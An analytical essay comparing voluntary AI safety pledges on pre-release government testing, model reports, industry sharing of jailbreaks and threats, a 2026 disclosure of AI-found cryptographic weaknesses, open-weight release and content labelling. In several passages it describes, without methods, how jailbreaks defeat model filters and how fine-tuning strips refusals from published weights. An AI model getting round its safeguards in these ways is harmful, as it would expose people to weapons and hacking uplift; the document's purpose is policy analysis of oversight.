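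Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", though he told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how to do it. A Meta spokesperson argued that, as an American company, Meta should have to comply only with American rules. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't meet burdensome requirements in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Others at the companies worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to releases.

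Meta's argument fits the testing statement better than it fits the British accounts of the summit, because the statement makes the country where a model is developed responsible for overseeing external evaluations. The argument is weaker as a case against any cooperation, because the US and UK had agreed to work together on testing and the statement encourages governments to do so. The UK also had its own reasons to want early access, since British users would get the models too.

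Some accounts contradict Politico's, or seem to. According to techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, the UK institute announced in its third progress report, in February 2024, that testing before release had begun. That is compatible with Politico's story if the models came from Google DeepMind. A participant in an online discussion contradicted the story more directly, reporting that they had heard privately that it was very wrong and that Google DeepMind wasn't the only company sharing models early. The participant attributed this to people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic. The claim is second-hand and anonymous, but anyone involved would find it hard to correct the story in public, because the facts concern models that companies are still keeping secret.

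Readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter later questioned whether the companies had made a promise in the first place. One suspected that the supposed agreement was only the Bletchley testing session, which produced no specific commitments from companies. Another found it odd that, if so, none of the companies had said so when journalists asked. In a longer reply, a reader concluded that there had probably been a verbal agreement and that the companies had violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific published commitments.

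That conclusion seems right, and the history before the summit supports it. Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* that Sunak had announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give UK researchers early access to their models. So these three companies had let the prime minister describe them as willing before Bletchley. But Clifford told MPs that written access agreements with the three were still under negotiation in November, and were "very complex documents" because of commercial and security concerns. He didn't mention any such negotiation with Meta. If a written promise existed in April 2024, it was most likely in one of these unpublished agreements, and outsiders can't know what it required.

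The companies' silence counts somewhat against them. They knew that the British government was telling Parliament and the public that they had agreed to early testing, and they seem to have let the claim stand. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had told MPs that the government had managed to "secure that landmark agreement". But companies have an obvious reason not to contradict a prime minister during delicate negotiations, so their silence doesn't prove that he was right.

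Journalists and MPs couldn't even establish which companies were supposed to have agreed. Clifford had counted nine, while Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* referred to four major developers, three of which had reportedly not provided access. When Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department about this in May 2024, a spokesperson replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The quoted answer did not address the access problem.

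In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the reported problems would be "a major concern" if accurate. It asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release, Computer Weekly reported. The committee also wanted the government to identify any developers that had refused, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*.

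The UK had a chance to settle the matter in writing at Seoul, less than a month after the Politico story, but the companies signed a text that mentions testing by their home governments "as appropriate". This offered the UK institute less than British ministers had already announced, though the wording may have been nearly final when the story appeared.

### From statements to agreements

The UK government told the committee in its January 2025 response that it was still working to secure access agreements with developers, according to the law firm Wiggin. It also planned to give the institute a statutory basis. Burges Salmon, another law firm, reported that the government intended to introduce legislation covering developers of the most powerful models.

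In practice, the UK institute's access expanded. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models since its founding, and that it worked voluntarily with developers before and after release. But when an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3, Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. This secrecy makes it difficult to tell which companies cooperate.

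Google DeepMind had a good record in 2024, but Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported concern among civil society groups that the company was failing to meet its commitments because of a new way of releasing models. Hersey also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with testing bodies.

Access also doesn't give testers any power over a release. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, argued in the Commons in 2026 that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's model Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Even a perfect test for biological weapons or hacking risks could miss that kind of harm, and an institute that found it could only advise the company to fix it.

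The United States had moved to signed agreements earlier. On 29 August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. They set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models from both companies before and after release. The agreements were firmer than any of the four pledges because they specified who would receive the models and when, but they were still voluntary and covered no other developers. They had an effect within months, when the US and UK institutes published joint pre-release tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

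A US executive order of June 2026 went further, calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

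This is the firmest government access so far, although the order is worded like the earlier pledges. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model now has to consider that the government has already taken a rival's models off the market. The 30 days of access are short compared with the six months that OpenAI spent on GPT-4. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework works, so outsiders can't check which models the government has tested or what it did with the results.

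Two companies have meanwhile given private evaluators much more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

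Embedded assessors are more likely than release-day testers to notice problems during training or internal use, which the Bletchley and Seoul texts barely cover. Their access is therefore deeper than anything in the pledges, and their right to publish strengthens it. But the companies chose the assessors and negotiated the terms, and no government gains access through them. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

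## Public reports and the sharing of threats and incidents

Signatories of the White House commitments promised to publish a report on each important new model, and the Hiroshima code recommends much the same. Signatories of the Seoul commitments mainly agreed to explain how they manage severe risks. None of these texts clearly obliges a company that finds a particular danger to tell a government or a competitor about it.

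### Reports on a model and reports on a process

Under item 6 of the White House commitments, each signatory agrees to publish a report on every significant new public release in scope. The report "should" include the safety evaluations the company ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. That wording is weaker than item 1, in which the companies "commit to publicly disclosing" their red-teaming and safety procedures in the same reports. A company therefore has less room to leave out how it tested a model than what it found.

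The commitments set no deadline for public reports, so it is unclear whether a company breaks its promise by publishing one late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. They also don't define a "significant" release.

Action 3 of the Hiroshima code, which is advisory, closely follows item 6. The G7 added human rights risks to the evaluations that a report should describe, and asked for reports clear enough to help users interpret a model's output. Developers should also keep their reports up to date. People often discover a model's weaknesses months after its launch, and a White House signatory has no duty to add them to its report. The G7 also wrote "releases" where the White House had "public releases", so the code arguably covers a model that a company offers only to selected customers.

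In paragraph VII of the Seoul text, in AGORA's copy, companies promise public transparency about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, from risk assessment to internal accountability. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risks, judging the safety framework and checking that the company follows it. Neither paragraph mentions model releases, so neither clearly requires a company to publish a report on a new model.

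Seoul signatories have some duty to report on models. The opening of the Seoul text repeats the White House heading on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, but omits the commitments to include test results and to report on each significant release.

Suppose that a company is about to release a model called Moss, and that it knows four things about it:

| What the company knows | White House item 6 | Hiroshima action 3 | Seoul commitments |
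|---|---|---|---|
| Moss often gives wrong drug doses in Swahili | Should be in the report | Should be in the report | Probably, as a limitation |
| It rates job applicants with foreign names lower | Should be in the report | Should be in the report | Not clearly |
| Testers got past its weapons filters in 6 of 100 attempts | Should be in the report | Should be in the report | Perhaps, as evidence about safeguards |
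| Its biology score was just below the company's threshold, and a committee approved the release | The score, if responsible to publish | The score | How the company set and applied the threshold |

Anyone judging the committee's decision needs to know both the biology score and the limit the company had set just above it. The White House report might include the score without the limit, while the Seoul material would include the limit but might not include the score. The Hiroshima code comes closest to covering both, since action 5 recommends that developers also publish their risk management policies, but it doesn't recommend that they connect the policy to the results for a particular model.

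### What companies may leave out

The White House text has one narrow exception. Companies should describe their evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The text has no exception for trade secrets, and the July preface describes publishing the results of risk assessments as an unqualified duty.

Action 3 of the Hiroshima code has no express exception. Developers should publish "meaningful information", which leaves them to decide what is meaningful. The code protects intellectual property in action 4, on sharing information, in a sentence about "such reporting". That phrase probably means the reporting described in action 4, although a company could try to apply the protection to its public reports too.

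The Seoul text has the widest exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company itself decides whether either exception applies. It is unclear whether the quoted condition covers both exceptions or only the commercial one. If it covers only the commercial one, a company could withhold information because of even a tiny increase in risk.

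Paragraph VIII has no exceptions, perhaps because revealing whether a company consults outsiders rarely endangers anyone. A company that consults no outsiders can comply by saying so.

Some exceptions are necessary. A report that printed a working method for getting past a model's weapons filters would help attackers more than it would help the public. But readers can't tell a justified omission from a convenient one. A company could reduce this problem by saying that it had left something out and on which ground, but none of the texts includes such a provision.

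### The Frontier Model Forum

Item 2 of the White House commitments covers sharing information with other companies and governments. Its heading lists safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but signatories promise only to "work toward" sharing such information. The definite commitment is to establish or join a forum for developing common standards and best practices, which a company could do without ever reporting a danger to the forum. The companies also promise to "engage closely" with governments, as appropriate.

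Six of the seven July signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Inflection AI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that launched the same month. The Forum had a mandate from the start to set up secure ways of sharing information about risks, but its members did not sign an agreement to do so until March 2025, 20 months later. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that it had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. Rivals that exchange confidential information must be careful not to break antitrust law, which forbids collusion. Before the agreement, the Forum had tried smaller steps, such as notifying researchers at other companies about jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) that Anthropic had published.

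The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who might be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

This is narrower than the White House heading, which refers to "trust and safety risks" in general. If a member discovered serious racial bias in a common training method, the agreement would not clearly cover it.

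If staff at one member company of the Frontier Model Forum find a jailbreak that defeats their filters on biological weapons, they can share it in confidence with the other five. Those companies can then try it on their own models, train their filters against it, add it to their tests or look for attackers who are already using it. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all for safety or security, so a company couldn't use a rival's jailbreak in its advertising.

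The scheme is voluntary, and the published descriptions mention no duty to pass on any particular finding. The full agreement isn't public. A comment on an online forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders can't examine whether or how the Forum would enforce the agreement. The commenter still sees some promise, because a company's lawyers and press office may let researchers share sensitive safety work with other developers even when they would never let them publish it.

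Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. Its May brief says the scheme has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but describes none of them. Neither document gives the number of reports exchanged, who sent them or how quickly anyone acted, so the published evidence isn't enough to tell whether the scheme is working well.

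One more specific account of its use comes from a weak source. *Frontier Model Forum*, a business article that cites Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began in April 2026 to share signs that Chinese developers were copying their models by training on the outputs. If this is accurate, members may be most willing to share information when doing so also protects their revenue. Copying can also be a safety problem, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

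In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Ratings reflect how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The scale should help a company that receives many reports decide which to deal with first.

The Forum planned in 2026 to try sharing its warnings with non-member companies. Until it does, most Seoul signatories, including xAI and Mistral, cannot get them through this agreement. If a jailbreak stops working on members' models, an attacker can still try it on non-members' models.

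### Incidents and trusted actors

Action 4 of the Hiroshima code is the only provision in the four main pledges that mentions incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's May brief distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Companies share information continuously, in several directions and usually by choice. An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority after a specific event, generally because a law or an agreement requires it.

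By that definition, the G7 asked for something closer to information sharing. In the heading of action 4, it encourages developers to "work towards" reporting incidents to one another and to governments, civil society and academia. The G7 didn't define an incident, name an authority to receive the reports or set a deadline. The detailed list under the heading covers evaluation reports, risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but not incidents. In action 2, on monitoring after release, the G7 also encourages developers to keep records of reported incidents. California and the EU have since made it a legal duty to report some incidents.

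The Forum argues in the brief for keeping voluntary sharing separate from legally required reporting. A company may stop warning others if a warning about a minor problem triggers a legal duty to report it. Broad definitions could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports. The Forum recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early warning signs, and formal reports for serious events.

This is sensible, but the Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions. Under the Forum's present arrangement, reports of near misses would also reach only its own members. The brief points to aviation as a field to learn from. American pilots can report near misses in confidence to a NASA programme, which publishes the reports with identifying details removed. Companies could get similar protection for their early warnings while still sharing them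 with governments and the public.

The opening of the Seoul text repeats the promise "to work toward information sharing" but doesn't specify who should share or about what. Paragraph VII is more useful because it covers details that companies can't publish. Companies should still share these with "trusted actors", including their home governments or a body that those governments appoint, as appropriate. The White House text has no such provision. However, the Seoul text doesn't define a trusted actor, so each company presumably chooses whom to trust.

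| Text | To other companies | To governments | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | "Work toward" sharing; join a forum | "Engage closely", as appropriate | Not named |
| Hiroshima code | Share information on risks and capabilities, as appropriate | Share the same information, as appropriate | Named, without a definition or deadline |
| Seoul commitments | "Work toward" sharing | Details that companies can't publish, as appropriate | Not named |

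### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A recent case shows how little these clauses settle. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help to keep the internet secure. The problem lies in the mathematics behind those methods. It doesn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

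Three days earlier, the NSA (the US code-breaking agency) and two other government bodies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private conversations had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, but VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all of them did.

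Anthropic had been more open about other results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In late November, the company published work on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed those results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them.

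Anthropic seems to hold back discoveries that might threaten something in current use and publish the rest. Security researchers have long had a similar custom of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else.

### Whether any pledge required the disclosure

The joint statement doesn't cite any of the pledges as a reason for telling the government. The companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities because they want to know what the models can do before release and because early discovery gives defenders time to act.

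The White House commitments may help to explain why the two companies were looking. Item 1 requires companies to give significant attention to how a model could help people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. But item 6 requires a company to publish a report only when it releases a model publicly, and the company may leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. Item 2 covers "dangerous or emergent capabilities", but its one definite requirement was to join a forum, which both companies had already done.

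Action 4 of the Hiroshima code fits the case better. It recommends, but does not require, telling relevant public authorities about dangerous capabilities "as appropriate". The case was also not an incident in the usual sense, because nobody had attacked anything. The Forum's brief gives a nearly identical situation as an example of voluntary information sharing, in which a developer briefs an agency on a new capability.

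The Seoul commitments come closest to requiring disclosure to the United States government, because both companies signed them and it is the home government of both. Paragraph I covers risk assessments before a model's release. Under paragraph VII, companies should share with trusted actors, including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. If the companies treated the models' skill at breaking codes as a possible severe risk, they should have told the government about it. But paragraph VII uses "should" and "as appropriate", so neither company would clearly have broken the commitments by staying silent.

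Even the Seoul text may cover only part of what the AI companies found, because it concerns the risks a model poses and how the company manages them. A company could tell its government that a model was dangerously good at finding weaknesses in encryption without revealing the weaknesses, which are what defenders need to know. The clauses on reporting flaws don't help either. Item 4 of the White House text covers rewards for outsiders who find flaws in AI systems, but here AI companies had found flaws in mathematics that everyone else depends on.

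None of the pledges required the disclosure. The US framework for government access to frontier models may have required it, but according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), its terms were still secret in September. The companies also had a practical reason to keep the government informed, because the NSA, according to VandeHei, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them.

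The request for a pause also shows the risk of reporting a discovery, since the government asked the companies that reported one to stop the research that had produced it. The Forum had warned in May that companies will share less if they fear that regulators or competitors will use what they share against them. The request may well have been justified, but the next company to make such a discovery could decide to wait before reporting it.

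The public learned far less than the government did. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that officials have not named the affected algorithms and that, as he understands it, the experts who know have had to promise secrecy. He fears that organisations will panic and rush to replace their encryption, which could be expensive and take important systems offline. The companies' decision to withhold their methods is easy to defend, but whether to name the algorithms is a harder question. Naming them would help system owners decide what to replace first, but it would also show attackers where to look, and some attackers have capable AI models too. Both the White House and Seoul exceptions would let a company withhold the names.

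Other governments also have a stake in this, because people worldwide use the same encryption. The joint statement mentions reports only to the US government. The Seoul text would have allowed the companies to tell other governments, since a foreign government can be a trusted actor, but it names only home governments. None of the pledges clearly entitles a country without a leading AI company of its own to hear about such a discovery before the public does.

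## Protection of model weights and room for open release

The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts all deal with protecting model weights from theft and leaks. None of them stops a company from publishing its own weights, which lets anyone obtain them without theft.

### The security clauses

Under item 3 of the White House commitments, companies treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as "core intellectual property". They promise to limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

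The insider-threat programme only has to match the protection a company gives its other valuable secrets, so a company that guards those badly could guard its weights equally badly and still keep the promise. In the CNAS commentary of July 2023, Tim Fist wanted companies to have some way of proving that they had met their commitments, because in security, doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough. He also noted that companies had an obvious financial reason to protect models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. But his colleague Bill Drexel thought AI companies, especially newer ones, might underestimate Chinese efforts to steal their models.

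Action 6 of the G7's Hiroshima code widens the White House clause on protecting model weights. Its security controls may also cover algorithms, servers and datasets, and they include physical security. The code asks organisations to limit access to weights to reduce the risk of "unauthorized access" as well as "unsanctioned release", so it also covers an intruder who uses or alters a model without copying it. Unlike the White House text, it asks for regular security reviews.

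The Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, repeat the White House heading but, unlike the White House text, list "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" among the measures that keep risks within a company's thresholds (Paragraph III). Security should therefore increase as models become more dangerous. METR found that companies made this commitment in the first frameworks it studied, promising to protect more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. Outside assessors have nevertheless given many companies low scores on weight security.

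| Text | What companies protect | How | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Unreleased weights of models in scope | Limited access, insider-threat programme, secure storage | Not mentioned; the fact sheet has one line |
| Hiroshima code | Weights, algorithms, servers and datasets | The same, plus physical security and regular reviews | Not mentioned |
| Seoul commitments | Unreleased weights of frontier models | Safeguards against outsiders and insiders, tied to thresholds | Not mentioned |
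| Chinese safety commitments | Data and infrastructure; weights not named | Encryption and access controls for data, penetration tests | "appropriate safety measures" |

### What "unreleased" leaves out

The White House text doesn't name anyone who has to sanction a release, so presumably the company does. A leak by an employee is unsanctioned, but if management decides to publish the same file, the release is sanctioned and the duty to protect the weights ends, because it covers only unreleased weights.

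The July fact sheet, in AGORA's copy, adds that the companies consider it vital for weights to "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". The first condition adds little, since a company that publishes its weights does so intentionally. The second is weak, because a company could consider a serious risk and publish anyway. It also appears only in the fact sheet, not in the commitments themselves. The red-teaming commitment does apply to open releases of models in scope, but it doesn't require a company to stop a release if the results are bad.

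This wording probably made it possible for Meta to sign. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 only days before the White House announcement, and a promise to keep all weights secret would have ended such releases. Similar wording in the Seoul text probably allowed Mistral, another open-weight developer, to sign it. This is an inference from the texts and the companies' practices at the time, but Meta's later behaviour supports it. Meta (2025) wrote its first safety framework "in line with" the Seoul commitments, and said in the same document that it intended to keep releasing models openly. 01.AI, which joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, specialises in open-source language models, according to MLex.

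A stricter clause might have kept these companies out altogether, and governments would then have lost their promises on testing and reporting as well.

### Open weights and the Seoul stopping rule

The Seoul text doesn't mention open release, but its stopping rule is harder to reconcile with it. A company should deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the company can add filters, ban users or withdraw it. None of these measures works on copies others have downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, warns that open-weight models can spread harmful capabilities rapidly and irreversibly, and that users can remove their safeguards quickly and cheaply. Fine-tuning is the usual method.

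Paragraph III gives modifying a system's behaviour and securing unreleased weights as examples of ways to keep risk down. Fine-tuning can undo changes to a system's behaviour, and securing the weights no longer applies once they are published.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at 70 on a biology test, and its new model scores 60 with its refusals switched off. A year later, better software tools and some extra training on biology papers raise the score to 75. The company can respond with stronger safeguards if the model is closed, but it can't add them to public weights running on computers it doesn't control. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to estimate in advance how capable other people could make the model, and leave a margin for error.

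In October 2023, the UK government suggested giving outside testers versions of a model without safeguards and letting them fine-tune it, since they couldn't otherwise fully assess the risks of distributing it widely.

The Seoul text supports the same approach. Paragraph I requires companies to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", and retraining an open model is foreseeable. If a model stays below a threshold only because it has learned to refuse dangerous requests, a company probably could not publish the weights and still comply with paragraph IV. On this reading, the Seoul commitments restrict open release more than the White House ones do, although the Seoul text never mentions it.

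Companies could get around the restriction because they set their own thresholds and because the commitments cover only models that at least match "the most advanced models". According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release open-weight models, open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. A developer could argue that a model a few months behind isn't a frontier model.

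### Meta's two frameworks

Meta's 2025 framework has three levels of risk. A model that gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic attack is high risk, and the rule is "Do not release" until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. If a model would "uniquely enable" such an attack and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta stops development. Several of the safeguards Meta lists, such as filtering for misuse, depend on someone continuing to run them. Meta also lists better monitoring of open models after release as a subject for further research.

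The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced the first in April 2026 and deals with open release more directly. When Meta tests the safeguards of a closed model, it assumes that attackers can only send the model requests. For an open-weight release, it also assumes that they can retrain the model. Before deciding whether to publish a model's weights, Meta trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. It also promises to update its published risk report when it releases the weights of a closed model. These measures are close to what the Seoul stopping rule seems to require.

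The new version looks looser in other respects. "Do not release" has become "Deploy with mitigations", and "Stop" has become "Develop with Mitigations", so the default has shifted from holding a model back to finding a way to deploy it. The change in practice is smaller than the change in wording, because the old framework also let Meta release a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced its risk to moderate. Meta also lowered the threshold for classing a model as dangerous, from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute to", so more models should now need safeguards.

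The framework is weakest on what counts as a sufficient safeguard for an open model. In its biology example, a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of requests in a biological weapons test, and 40% when testers use typical attack methods. These figures mean little for a model that people can download, since an attacker can train the refusals away. Under its own rule about attackers, Meta should repeat the test after retraining the model as an attacker would, but it gives no figure for how well the safeguards must then hold up.

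### The open-source line in the Chinese commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) mention open release, unlike the three texts above. In the first commitment, companies promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The 2025 revision from CnAISDA keeps the line. Its Chinese wording is a little more specific than the English because it ties the duty to the act of release, referring to taking corresponding safety measures *when* open-sourcing.

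The Chinese drafters treated open release as a normal part of business that needs some care. Several signatories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish weights, so a text that omitted open release would have ignored much of what they do.

The line on open models doesn't specify any measures, so a company could arguably comply by adding a usage policy to the download page. It doesn't mention that a release is permanent, or require a company to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The risk "baselines" in the same commitment could serve as a limit, but the text doesn't connect them to the decision to publish. Zhipu signed both this text, with its vague promise about open models, and the Seoul commitments, which contain a much firmer rule but never apply it explicitly to open models.

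### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the model scored close to Western frontier models on popular benchmarks, but that its hacking abilities were far behind theirs in a British test.

Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3.

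This kind of safeguard suits open models better than refusals do. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, and fine-tuning can bring it back fairly easily. If the model never learned the skill, an attacker has to find the material and teach it. But the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3, so Moonshot still gave the public a far more capable hacking model than its last one. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the filtering probably left in place whatever the base had already learned about hacking.

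Moonshot isn't among the Seoul signatories or the first 17 companies that signed the Chinese commitments, so neither list explains its decision. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the announcement to growing fears that more autonomous AI could make hacking much worse. Maier calls Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced the model's abilities frank and unusual for a product launch. He also points out that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November. After publication, Moonshot could no longer respond to an outsider's warning by withholding the weights.

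### The arguments about open release

Meta's main argument for open release is that outside researchers can inspect a model and assess its abilities for themselves when its weights are public. Meta expects this to improve both trust and the science of testing. The argument has some force because none of the main pledges gives a named outsider the right to test a closed model, while anyone with enough computing power can test an open one without asking. However, most of this testing happens after release, so it can improve the next model but comes too late to keep a dangerous one private.

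Meta argues that a company should weigh a model's benefits alongside its risks, so that safeguards don't remove the benefits the company set out to provide. It concedes that both are hard to measure, and gives access for scientific research as an example of a clear benefit that is very hard to quantify.

Paul Scharre of CNAS called the fact sheet's line on releasing weights "a gaping hole in the voluntary commitments". Less responsible people can remove a model's safeguards once they have the weights, and he noted that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 model appeared online within a day. Safeguards can thus be removed quickly, but the uncensored model wasn't necessarily dangerous, since Llama 2 was well behind the frontier. Fist argued more broadly that many of the other promises become much less valuable if governments allow companies to open-source frontier models.

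The promise to reward people who report flaws is a good example. Michael Depp, also of CNAS, explained that when a company runs a model itself, it can fix a reported flaw for every user at once. With an open model, each user has to fix their own copy, and a badly handled report may reveal the weakness to attackers.

As a compromise, *Beyond the Binary* proposes several levels of openness, chosen according to how safe a developer has shown a model to be and the setting. It criticises treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has established how to do it safely. The Seoul text would allow this approach, since companies may consider the setting when they define thresholds, and a company could set a lower threshold for publishing weights than for running the same model behind filters. But the company would also judge whether it had shown the model to be safe enough, and it could not take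 back published weights if it was wrong.

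## Labelling of AI-generated content

Three of the four main pledges call for AI companies to mark what their models produce, so that people can tell it from photographs, recordings and writing by humans. The Bletchley testing statement doesn't mention labelling. The three pledges cover the tools that make the content but don't mention the platforms where people post it, even though those platforms also affect whether anyone sees a label.

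### What the clauses cover

Item 5 of the White House commitments covers sound and images but not text. Companies agree to develop "robust mechanisms", which can be provenance data, watermarks or both. They also promise tools for checking whether a piece of content came from their system. This promise is the most concrete part of the item, although it doesn't specify that the public can use the tools.

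The promise to mark content applies only to systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark. The company has no deadline for developing one, so it could spend years releasing image generators that don't mark their output. The item also exempts content that is "readily distinguishable from reality", such as an obvious cartoon, and content designed to be recognisable as the company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice. The second exemption makes sense while the voice is used only in the assistant, but if someone copies it into a fake news bulletin, listeners who don't know the voice get no warning that it is AI-generated.

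Action 7 of the Hiroshima code covers AI-generated content in general, including text, but the G7 asks for marking only "where technically feasible". In October 2023 a developer could plausibly have replied that nobody could mark text reliably. That became harder to argue in 2024, when Google put a text watermark into its Gemini products. The code also says developers should "endeavor" to build detection tools, this time explicitly for users. Unlike the White House and Seoul texts, it encourages notices that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

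The Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, have one line on labelling, in which companies affirm their commitment to "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated". The line again omits text, and it also omits the detection tool and the White House exemptions. Without those exemptions, it arguably covers cartoons. It names no method and sits outside the numbered paragraphs on which companies must report.

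### How the marks work and how they get lost

Most signed provenance data follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe co-founded. Google, Meta and OpenAI have announced plans to use C2PA data, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). An image generator attaches a cryptographically signed record to each file, stating, for example, which tool made it. Anyone with the right software can check whether the record has changed since it was signed. A valid signature doesn't show that the image is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes a file's history, which C2PA records, from whether its content truthfully represents events.

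The record is stored separately from the picture's pixels. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that a screenshot copies the pixels but not the record, and that some social media sites remove the record during upload. An image with no record could therefore be an ordinary photograph or an AI image that has lost its record. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that treating a missing record as suspicious would work only if people also attached records to real photographs.

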